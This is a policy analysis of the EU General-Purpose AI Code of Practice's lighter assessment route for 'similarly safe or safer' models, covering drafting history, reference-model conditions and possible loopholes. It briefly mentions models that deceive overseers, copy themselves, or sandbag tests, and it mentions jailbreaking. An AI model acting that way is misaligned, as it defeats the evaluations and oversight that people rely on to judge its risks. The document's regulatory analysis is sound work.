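# Reduced assessment for "similarly safe or safer" models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

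## The EU rules on the most capable AI models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and companies that follow it put each of these models through a long risk assessment before release. They may assess a new model less extensively if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

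### Models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model, in the Act's sense, can competently do many different kinds of task and can serve as a component in many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The European Commission uses training compute as a first test. If a model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, and it can generate text, speech, images or video, the Commission will normally treat it as general-purpose. (A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.)

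A smaller group of these models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* ties that risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The capability standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it two years later.

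The law also sets a fixed threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, so developers train such models on thousands of chips at once. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model still lacks high-impact capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties.

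When the Code came out, the 10^25 threshold already covered many models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find other ways to narrow the group. The consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original figure.

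Developers of models with systemic risk have four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives in full. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

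These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

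### The Code and its signatories

Article 55 obliges a developer to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how much testing that requires or who should do it. The Code's Safety and Security chapter provides that detail. Signing the chapter is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission an adequate alternative means of meeting the same legal duties. Article 55 reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised European standards, which are formal technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, so CSET slightly overstated the benefit of signing by describing it as a "presumption of conformity". Until such a standard exists, developers "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

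The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must meet the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The safety chapter has little practical effect on many of the smaller signatories because they have no model with systemic risk. The Commission lets such companies choose whether to sign that chapter.

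According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also draws on the Code when assessing the alternative methods that non-signatories propose.

### The full assessment

The core of the chapter is a four-step process in Measure 1.2, which this report calls the full assessment. It distinguishes three properties of a model. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as inventing a source when it cannot supply a real one. An affordance is something in the model's set-up or surroundings that widens the range of effects it can have, such as access to a web browser. Two models with the same capabilities can therefore carry different risks if one is more likely to deceive its users or can run commands on a live server.

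The process starts with identification. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, using what it knows about the model itself, about similar models and about past incidents, and works out which of them are systemic. Four risks go on the list in every case:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes the resulting harm significantly greater. Accidents count as well as attacks.
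- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives its overseers or copies itself elsewhere.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, particularly over long conversations in which people do not notice the influence.

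For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. A biological scenario might describe a person with basic laboratory training who uses the model to fix failed steps in growing a pathogen.

The signatory then analyses the risks, again one by one. It gathers information that is not specific to the model, such as scientific literature, incident databases and interviews with experts. It runs evaluations on the model, uses the scenarios to trace how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The analysis also uses information from monitoring after the model's release.

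In the third step, the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with tiers defined in its Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company manages these risks. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must also include a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after testing, or users get around its safeguards. CSET points out that companies choose how much risk to accept. However, they must commit to the criteria beforehand and cannot quietly adjust them when a release is due.

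If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must address it before going ahead. It can add safety mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output, and security mitigations against theft of the model. It can also restrict or cancel the release. The signatory then repeats the assessment, starting from risk identification, and may put the model on the market only if the risks are acceptable.

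A signatory completes this process at least once before release. It repeats the process when it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. For its most capable models, it normally repeats the process every six months. It can reuse parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain amount of additional training, which do not have to meet the standard described next.

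### What a rigorous evaluation demands

Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 300 multiple-choice questions about virology and score a model by the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but a score alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Appendix 3 of the chapter therefore sets a standard for the evaluations in a full assessment, and running a set of questions once would fall well short of it.

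An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the test as the evaluators ran it. Ways to show this include using a large enough sample, repeating runs under different conditions, and making sure the test questions were not in the training data. External validity, which is harder to establish, means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. For example, a high score on virology questions may be a poor guide to whether the model can help someone in a laboratory. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the results.

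Evaluations also require elicitation, which means bringing out the most that a model can do. Suppose a model solves 4 of 20 hacking tasks when testers only type in the question. With a command line, more computing time and several attempts at each task, the same model might solve 11. The first figure depends as much on the testers' effort as on the model's ability. Signatories must therefore put in at least as much effort as the people misusing the model in their risk scenarios could, and must test it with the kinds of tools it will have in real use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test. If the case for release depends on safeguards, evaluators must attack those safeguards too.

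Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field among the signs that they are qualified. Teams also need adequate access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough engineering support to notice when a software bug or a refusal has artificially lowered a score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods.

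For each systemic risk, both the signatory's own staff and qualified independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody suitable can proceed without them, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The only other exception is for a similarly safe or safer model.

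### The Model Report

The signatory sets out the results in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report gives a detailed case that the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail. It covers all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and how testers obtained them, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality permits, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

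The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it hands over an interim version with the main justification. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier justification, it has to finish a new full assessment and an updated report before releasing the change.

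### The provision for similar models

Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, a signatory may compare a new model with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. If the new model brings no material increase in a given systemic risk, some duties no longer apply to that risk, including the use of outside evaluators. This matters most to companies that sell a large model together with smaller, cheaper versions and revise each several times a year. Twenty business days is four working weeks, so a company that released monthly updates would barely finish one round of evaluations before the next was due, and evaluating a minor update might reveal almost nothing. The reduced assessment is legitimate as long as the difference between the two models is small. The company judges this itself, partly using light-weight benchmarks, which are quick tests whose scores serve as a proxy for a model's capabilities.

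## Why the Code has a lighter route and how the wording was reached

The independent experts who wrote the Code added the lighter route for similar models during drafting. They published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and around 1,000 stakeholders were involved, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The route resulted largely from a dispute among these stakeholders over whether developers should have to let outsiders test a model before release. Most of the wording changes between drafts concern when a developer could skip outside testing.

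### The drafts of November and December 2024

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) committed developers to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for models with systemic risk. The AI Office or other third parties could do the testing. The draft made no exception for models that resembled earlier ones, but the chairs included among their open questions when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary".

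Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required outside assessors for a given risk only if the developer could not show that its model posed no additional risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if the developer lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. Similarity to a model already on the market counted as evidence of no additional risk.

The December definition of similarity required the two models to match in architecture, training process, data, training compute, capabilities, safeguards and expected use. The match had to be so close that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would expect a very similar risk profile. In practice, the developer would have had to guess what most researchers thought, because developers don't poll them before a release. If in doubt, the developer could ask the AI Office.

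The draft required much less of the earlier model, which only had to be on the EU market. It could belong to a competitor, and nobody needed to have assessed it thoroughly. A developer could therefore have skipped outside testing by pointing to a model whose risks were poorly understood.

The chairs said they were trying to satisfy both developers and other stakeholders. Developers had told them that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside assessment could be onerous and unnecessary, and that it might become, in effect, a system of pre-approval. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory outside testing before any release. The chairs compromised by requiring outside testing only where a model might add risk or the developer lacked expertise.

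### Two kinds of comparison in March 2025

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reversed the default by requiring outside assessment of every systemic risk the developer had identified, unless the model qualified for an exemption or the developer could not find a suitable assessor. The requirement no longer depended on whether the developer lacked in-house expertise. The chairs also replaced the imagined vote of safety researchers with criteria developers could check, and created two separate ways to qualify for the exemption.

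One lighter route was for a "safely derived model", which a developer makes directly from a "safe originator model", for example by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run). The other was for a model "similarly safe as or safer than" an earlier one, whether or not the two were related.

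| | Safely derived model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the earlier model | Made directly from it | Any |
| Benchmark scores | No higher on general capabilities, within a negligible margin of error | No higher on relevant capabilities and risks, with no stated margin |
| Changes that ruled it out | Any that would foreseeably raise capabilities or weaken safeguards | Any additional capabilities, affordances or types of input and output |
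| Main savings | Repeated risk analysis, an early report on the model to the AI Office, and outside assessment before release | Outside assessment before release |

In both cases the developer also had to foresee no new ways for the model to cause large-scale harm.

The March draft closed most of the gap in the December version by setting conditions for the earlier model too. That model had to be on the market, with no known material safety or security flaws, and the developer needed a good understanding of how it worked. The draft assumed that understanding for the developer's own models and for fully open-source ones, which made it hard to use a competitor's closed model as the earlier model. The earlier model also had to have gone through the Code's risk process with an acceptable result. For similarly safe models, the draft waived this last condition if the earlier model had been on the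 market before 2 May 2025.

The chairs called the rule on derived models "tightly-scoped", warned that an overly broad definition of similar models "would potentially open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. But a few pages later, their draft contained a broader definition, which let a developer skip outside assessment for a model it had trained from scratch if the scores were no higher and the other criteria were met.

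METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, showed how a company might have put this draft into practice. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, includes a section on safely derived models among the developer's standard procedures for assessing risk, alongside planning and checks during training. That suggests companies would have used the comparison routinely. METR also notes that scores on its example cyber and biology benchmarks do not map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm, which complicates any rule that treats equal scores as a sign of equal risk.

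### The reasons for testing some models less

The legal basis for the lighter route is the AI Act's call for measures in proportion to the risk. The chairs applied this principle in recital (c), one of the introductory paragraphs that guide how to read the Code. Under the March version of the recital, a developer should assess a model more thoroughly if the risk is higher, the model's capabilities are more uncertain, or the developer has less expertise. The developer may do less if it can "objectively and reasonably" assume that the model will behave like others already safely on the market.

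This is a sound principle, but it depends on how the developer knows that the models are alike, and one of the main ways to find out is the thorough testing that the developer hopes to avoid. The recital also counts it in a model's favour if earlier models have been on the market without systemic risks materialising, which is fairly weak evidence when the harm is rare. A model with a 5% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe would still have a 95% chance of not doing so in its first year.

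The final recital in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is shorter. It keeps the principle that scrutiny should match the risk, and adds that signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

The most practical argument for the lighter route is that it avoids duplicated work. If a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version is no better at anything, a second month of biology tests will probably repeat the results of the first. The people who run those tests are scarce, and they could be testing a model that might have new capabilities. The March draft applied the same reasoning to individual evaluations. If a simple but rigorous test conclusively ruled out a level of risk, the developer did not need to run a more elaborate one. The chairs wanted developers to concentrate on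 "what really counts" without increasing risk.

Six weeks after the final text came out, Siméon Campos, the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gave a talk called *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). He asked the audience to imagine a company training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. These are the large, medium and small models in Anthropic's Claude family. If the company can show that Opus is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the effort goes into Opus and little is left to do for Sonnet and Haiku. Campos presented this as one way the Code stays focused on the most capable models.

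The route suits this example well because the company compares weaker models with a stronger one that it has just assessed in full. The condition about safeguards matters because a small model that readily answers dangerous questions could pose more risk than a larger one that refuses. Comparing this year's Opus with last year's is harder. The newer model is probably better at many things, so the company has to show that none of the improvements matter for the risk in question.

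In a note to the March draft, the chairs acknowledged that external assessors could bring more expertise and give independent assurance even when a model seems to add nothing new. A developer that wrongly believes its new model is no more dangerous is unlikely to discover the mistake if it consults only its own staff.

### How many models the drafters expected

The chairs assumed in all three drafts that there would be few models with systemic risk and few companies making them. In November and December they said that if this proved wrong, they might need a more detailed system of tiers that put most of the duties on the riskiest models. By March they thought information from the AI Office had confirmed the assumption. An accompanying FAQ gave an estimate of 5 to 15 companies.

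Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open models, disputed the figure in *EU AI Act* (2025). It saw more and more small teams reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on other people's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of AI, accepted that the rules were narrowly targeted. It cited an analysis in which the research group Epoch AI counted only about 25 models above the threshold at the time.

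These numbers measure different things, and a handful of companies can release many models. The final Code has no general system of tiers, even though the chairs' statement of July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. The comparison with an earlier model partly serves the purpose of tiers, since it lets a company save its full effort for models that might add risk. If the estimates are right, a large share of future releases could go through the lighter route.

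### What companies and civil society asked for

Companies wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, gives the fullest statement of this position. It proposes that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when three conditions all hold: the model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacks the expertise to assess them, and the developer can find a qualified assessor. In the December draft, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough. Large developers employ many evaluation specialists, so under this proposal they would rarely have met all three.

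The submission's legal argument is that Recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions both internal and external testing, leaves the choice to the developer. The chairs had cited the same recital in December to support requiring outside assessment in some cases and not in others. The submission also argues on practical grounds that the science of evaluation is young, there are few expert assessors, and compulsory assessments would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. An earlier submission in the same register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, had made a similar complaint about reports that companies would have had to produce every six months.

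CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, took much the same view of external assessment. The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on CCIA's policy site, argued that lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act. It added that companies would have less reason to sign a Code that went beyond the law. It described the new terms "safe originator model" and "safely derived model" as "positive in principle", but said they should fit the guidelines the Commission was preparing on companies that fine-tune existing models.

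Hugging Face, where many developers start from somebody else's model, also welcomed the rule on derived models because it avoided duplicated effort. The Ada Lovelace Institute was more worried that developers would excuse themselves from outside scrutiny. It thought the March draft had weakened the safeguards considerably since November, but praised the chairs for making it harder than in December for companies to exclude themselves from independent assessment.

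### What the final text settled

In July 2025 the chairs renamed the March draft's "safe originator model" the "safe reference model" and replaced the "safely derived model" with the wider category of "similarly safe or safer models". A new model no longer has to be derived from the reference model to qualify for any of the reductions. The chairs also returned to December's approach of judging similarity separately for each systemic risk, so a model can count as similar for biological risk and still need a full assessment for cyber offence.

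Outside assessment remains the default for every systemic risk, although the companies wanted it to be voluntary. Even a developer with plenty of in-house expertise has to use outside evaluators. But the Code includes two of the companies' three conditions. A developer is exempt for a risk that the new model does not materially increase, and also when an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

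The March draft would have required a separate report on each new model within four weeks of the developer notifying the AI Office, often before training had finished. The industry submission asked the chairs to remove this requirement, and the final chapter does not include it. However, the chairs also dropped a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models in March, then brought one back in July for each signatory's most capable models.

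Hugging Face's wish for less repeated work is now part of recital (c). The Ada Lovelace Institute's concern was partly addressed. Outside assessment is still required by default, and the earlier model has to meet conditions that did not exist in December. But the developer decides for itself whether its new model qualifies, and the March draft had already dropped the suggestion that it could ask the AI Office in cases of doubt. The standard is also looser than it was in March. Both categories in that draft required benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's, apart from a negligible margin of error for derived models. The test in the final text is whether risk has materially increased, so a developer can accept a small gain in capability if it concludes that the gain does not materially increase risk.

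## Which models can serve as the safe reference

Appendix 2.1 of the chapter sets three conditions for the earlier model in a comparison:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into it, which covers such things as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations.
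3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The conditions apply separately to each systemic risk, so a company might use one earlier model as the reference for biological risk and another for cyber offence. The reference is also a single version of a model. Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues define "model" as all the important versions taken together, but make an exception for comparisons. If a company offers the same model with and without a web browser, it has to choose one version as the reference.

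For a model released since the Code came out, the first condition requires a full assessment. The signatory itself decides whether the result is acceptable, and the AI Office must receive the report but doesn't have to approve it. Timing can still be a problem for a company that launches a large model and smaller models from the same family on the same day, as in Campos's example of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. One solution is a single Model Report for all of them, which the Code permits when the assessment of one model makes no sense without the others. A company that sends only an interim report at launch probably has to wait up to 15 business days for the complete one before using the large model as a reference.

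### Models from before the Code

No model could have completed the Code's assessment when the Code came out, so without an exception for older models, the first new releases would have had no reference model. The March draft set the cut-off for older models at 2 May 2025, the AI Act's deadline for finishing the Code. The chairs missed that deadline, and the final text uses the publication date, 10 July 2025. The exception never expires, and the older model doesn't have to be still on sale.

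An older model can therefore serve as the safe reference without a full assessment, a finding that its risks are acceptable or a Model Report. If the signatory developed the model, the second condition is also met, because under the Code signatories count as having enough visibility into all their own models. This is true even if the company never tested whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen.

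The third condition is therefore the only real check on a company's own older models, and it is weak. It requires a company to have no reasons for concern, which may be because it tested the model thoroughly or because it hardly tested it. A company that looked hard for dangerous capabilities in 2025 and found some is less likely to meet the condition than one that didn't look. The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin for gaps in their knowledge of the reference model, but only when they assess the second condition.

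The AI Act's deadlines make the gap last longer. A model released before 2 August 2025 doesn't have to comply until August 2027, so it can justify lighter assessments of newer models for two years before anyone has to assess it. If the developer retires it before then, it may never be assessed. The cut-off for serving as a reference without a full assessment is about three weeks earlier, so a model released in late July 2025 gets the extra time to comply but must complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference.

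The law firm Jones Day (2025) noted that it is also unclear how the Act treats a model that was released before August 2025, then modified and re-released after that date. If the modified version counts as new, its developer has to comply immediately, and the original is the obvious candidate for the reference model.

### Grok 4 as a test case

xAI released Grok 4 just before the Code came out. On 10 July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4* (2025), wrote that it had come out the night before and was available to developers and paying subscribers. An evening launch in California falls in the early morning of the next day in Brussels, so the gap was probably a matter of hours.

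A model released a few hours before the chapter was published can meet the cut-off, because the Code refers to publication and not to a calendar date. However, the model must have been available in the EU by then, because the European Commission defines placing on the market as first availability on the Union market. Microsoft's model catalogue gives 9 July as Grok 4's release date, but this doesn't establish whether the model was available in the EU before publication. METR's example framework words the rule slightly differently, as "before July 10, 2025", and Grok 4 might miss that cut-off by Brussels time.

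Suppose Grok 4 did meet the first condition. It meets the second automatically because xAI built it, so the remaining question is whether there were reasonable grounds for concern. A week after the launch, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests xAI had run and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. xAI later published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August. Grok 4 could therefore meet the first two conditions even though outsiders had no test results when the Code came out.

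One concern was that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this, and the behavior is hard to connect to any of the four named risks except perhaps harmful manipulation. Microsoft's tests are more relevant. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its safeguards, and a model that is easier to jailbreak is more useful to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

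Still, a model can be worse than its competitors without posing an unacceptable risk, and each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. xAI could have concluded in good faith that Grok 4 met the third condition, while another company with the same evidence might have decided it didn't.

xAI soon had a product for which such a reference would have been useful. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a faster and cheaper model that reasons nearly as well as Grok 4. The AI Act's duties applied to it because it came out after 2 August. If xAI had presented it as similarly safe, the lighter assessment would have rested on a model that had never been through the full one.

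### The use of 2025 models in late 2026

The chairs' statement of July 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. These models are of little use as references for a flagship model today, because the new model must score at most slightly higher than the reference on the relevant benchmarks, and companies release flagships that are better than last year's.

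The developer also faces a practical difficulty because it needs scores for both models on current benchmarks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* covers cyber capabilities and how well the model helps with research and development. To use Grok 4 as a reference with the same tests, xAI would have to keep a working copy of Grok 4 and run the tests on it too.

The older models are more useful for small, cheap releases. But a developer whose new model is no better than the mid-2025 frontier could instead argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and shouldn't be subject to these duties at all. The date rule matters most when that argument fails, or when a new model has improved in some areas but not others. For example, METR lists removing hazardous biology from training data as a possible safeguard. A 2026 model trained that way might be far better than Claude Opus 4 at writing software but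 no better at virology. Claude Opus 4 could then be a reasonable reference for biological risk, but not for cyber offence.

A new model can match the models of 2025 and still be unsafe, though. METR notes that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly having reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and added corresponding safeguards. A new model with the same knowledge of biology but weaker safeguards would be more dangerous. If the case that Claude Opus 4 is safe depends on its safeguards, a reliable jailbreak discovered in 2026 could be a reason to stop using the model as a reference.

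### Another company's model

A signatory may also compare its model with another company's. It might want to do this if it is releasing its first model of this size, or if it has built on a model that anyone can download. Most companies that adapt existing models don't need to make this comparison, because under the European Commission's guidelines they become responsible for a new model only if modifying the original takes more than a third of the compute used to train it.

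The Code assumes sufficient visibility into another company's model if the signatory has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, "including the model parameters". The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. A competitor's closed model is therefore a poor candidate, because the signatory can pay for access and measure what the model can do, but can't see how it works or which safeguards surround it.

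Downloadable weights give the signatory much more information. It can run any benchmark, study the model's internal workings, and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests to see what it is capable of. But the weights don't contain the relevant training data or earlier test results that a full assessment also draws on where appropriate. They also don't record how the developer trained the model or how people use it, both of which a Model Report describes.

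The missing training data may be the most serious gap. If the reference model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its score on that benchmark will be too high. The new model will then look less capable by comparison, and the signatory may wrongly conclude that it adds no risk. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is unlikely to show whether the training data included 300 particular virology questions.

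Weights alone are therefore not enough for the automatic assumption. The chapter's glossary supports this reading because it defines "including" as introducing a minimum set of items, with more to be expected. METR reads the rule the same way and asks for "weights and training details". A signatory that has only the weights can still try to show that its visibility is sufficient in a given case. The Code directs signatories to widen their safety margin if they lack information about the reference, and this instruction would have little use if they always had complete information.

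The other company's model also has to meet the first condition. Models that non-signatories such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba released before 10 July 2025 can qualify by release date, but their later models qualify only if the companies carry out the Code's assessment anyway and send the AI Office a Model Report, so the downloadable models from these companies that can serve as references are mostly from mid-2025 or earlier. The AI Office treats Model Reports as confidential, so even if the other developer has signed the Code, the company seeking reduced assessment may need that developer's help to confirm that the model meets the condition.

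### Whether a similar model can become a reference

Suppose a company puts model A through the full assessment and then releases model B as similarly safe to A. It later develops model C, which is closer to B than to A. The Code doesn't settle whether B can be the reference for C. If it can, a company could release a long chain of models in which each is slightly more capable than the last and only the first has been through outside testing.

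The case against using B is that the first condition requires a reference to have "completed the full" assessment, and B skipped part of it. If A stops being a valid reference, one option the Code gives the company is to complete B's "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that B had not already completed it. METR's example framework fits this reading, because its imaginary developer would then "complete the full risk assessment processes" for models like B.

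On the other side, Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before every release and makes no exception for similar models. The exemption from outside testing is in Appendix 3.5, which is part of the instructions for that assessment. On this view, a company that uses the exemptions has still completed the full assessment in the form the Code prescribes for B. Otherwise the company would break Measure 1.2 every time it released a similar model, which the chairs can't have intended. B also has its own finding of acceptable risk and its own Model Report, so it meets the rest of the first condition.

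This second argument is good evidence that the company was allowed to release B, but weaker evidence that B is a suitable reference, since a company can comply by using an exemption without doing all the assessment work. The chairs also wrote in recital (i) that the Code should be read in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and long chains would work against that aim. The date rule shows that a reference need not always have had a full assessment, but it covers only a fixed group of models that existed before the full assessment was introduced. On balance, the reading that rules out chains is stronger.

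It wouldn't burden companies much either. They could compare C with A, and if C differs too much from A to count as similar, a new full assessment is probably due. B could still be a reference for any risk on which it had full testing. If the company used the lighter route for B on biology but not on cyber offence, it could reasonably compare C with B on cyber offence.

The AI Office could settle the question, but it doesn't appear to have done so publicly. The European Commission has said that the AI Office may issue guidance on concepts in the Code and will review the text at least every two years, so the first review would be due by mid-2027. The Commission's questions and answers on the final Code, last updated on 20 July 2026, don't cover reference models.

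Signatories also discuss the Code with the AI Office in a joint taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July 2026 meeting covered monitoring models after release, copyright, and what companies may do when a competitor releases an unsafe model. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the previous meeting focused on risk forecasting and harmful manipulation.

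### When a reference loses its status

A model can stop being a valid reference after other models have come to depend on it. The causes follow from the three conditions, though the Code doesn't list them. A serious incident might occur, or a better test might reveal a capability the developer had missed. An older model might also do badly when its developer assesses it for the August 2027 deadline.

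The signatory then has six months to find another reference for the dependent model. If it can't, it must treat that model like any other and complete the work it skipped, including outside testing. The Code does not require the signatory to take the model off the market in the meantime.

The six-month deadline is long compared with the Code's other time periods. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for outside evaluators, and lists at least another 20 as appropriate for most evaluations, which together come to about eight weeks. A company that replaces its models every few months could retire the dependent model before the deadline and never do the tests.

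Other parts of the Code can require action before the six months end. A serious incident involving the reference model can be grounds for updating the dependent model's own Model Report within a reasonable time, and that update requires a new full assessment. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that no longer considers a model's risks acceptable must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

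How much the delay matters depends on why the reference model no longer qualifies. If the signatory discovers that it knew too little about another company's training data, the dependent model may still be safe, and a few months to find a better comparison seems reasonable. But if the reference model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the dependent model may well be too, because the signatory justified its release by arguing that the two were alike. The signatory should then act under Measure 4.2 immediately, although it also decides how serious the problem is.

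The delay could be longer in a chain, where B relies on A as its reference and C relies on B. If A loses its status, the company has six months to deal with B. The Code doesn't specify whether the deadline for C starts at the same time or only once B loses its status. If it starts only then, C could stay on the market for up to a year after A lost its status.

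## The three conditions for calling a new model similar

Once a company has a valid reference model, it has to show that the new model is similar enough. Appendix 2.2, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, has three conditions, and the new model must meet all of them:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
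2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and it has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

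### One risk and one version at a time

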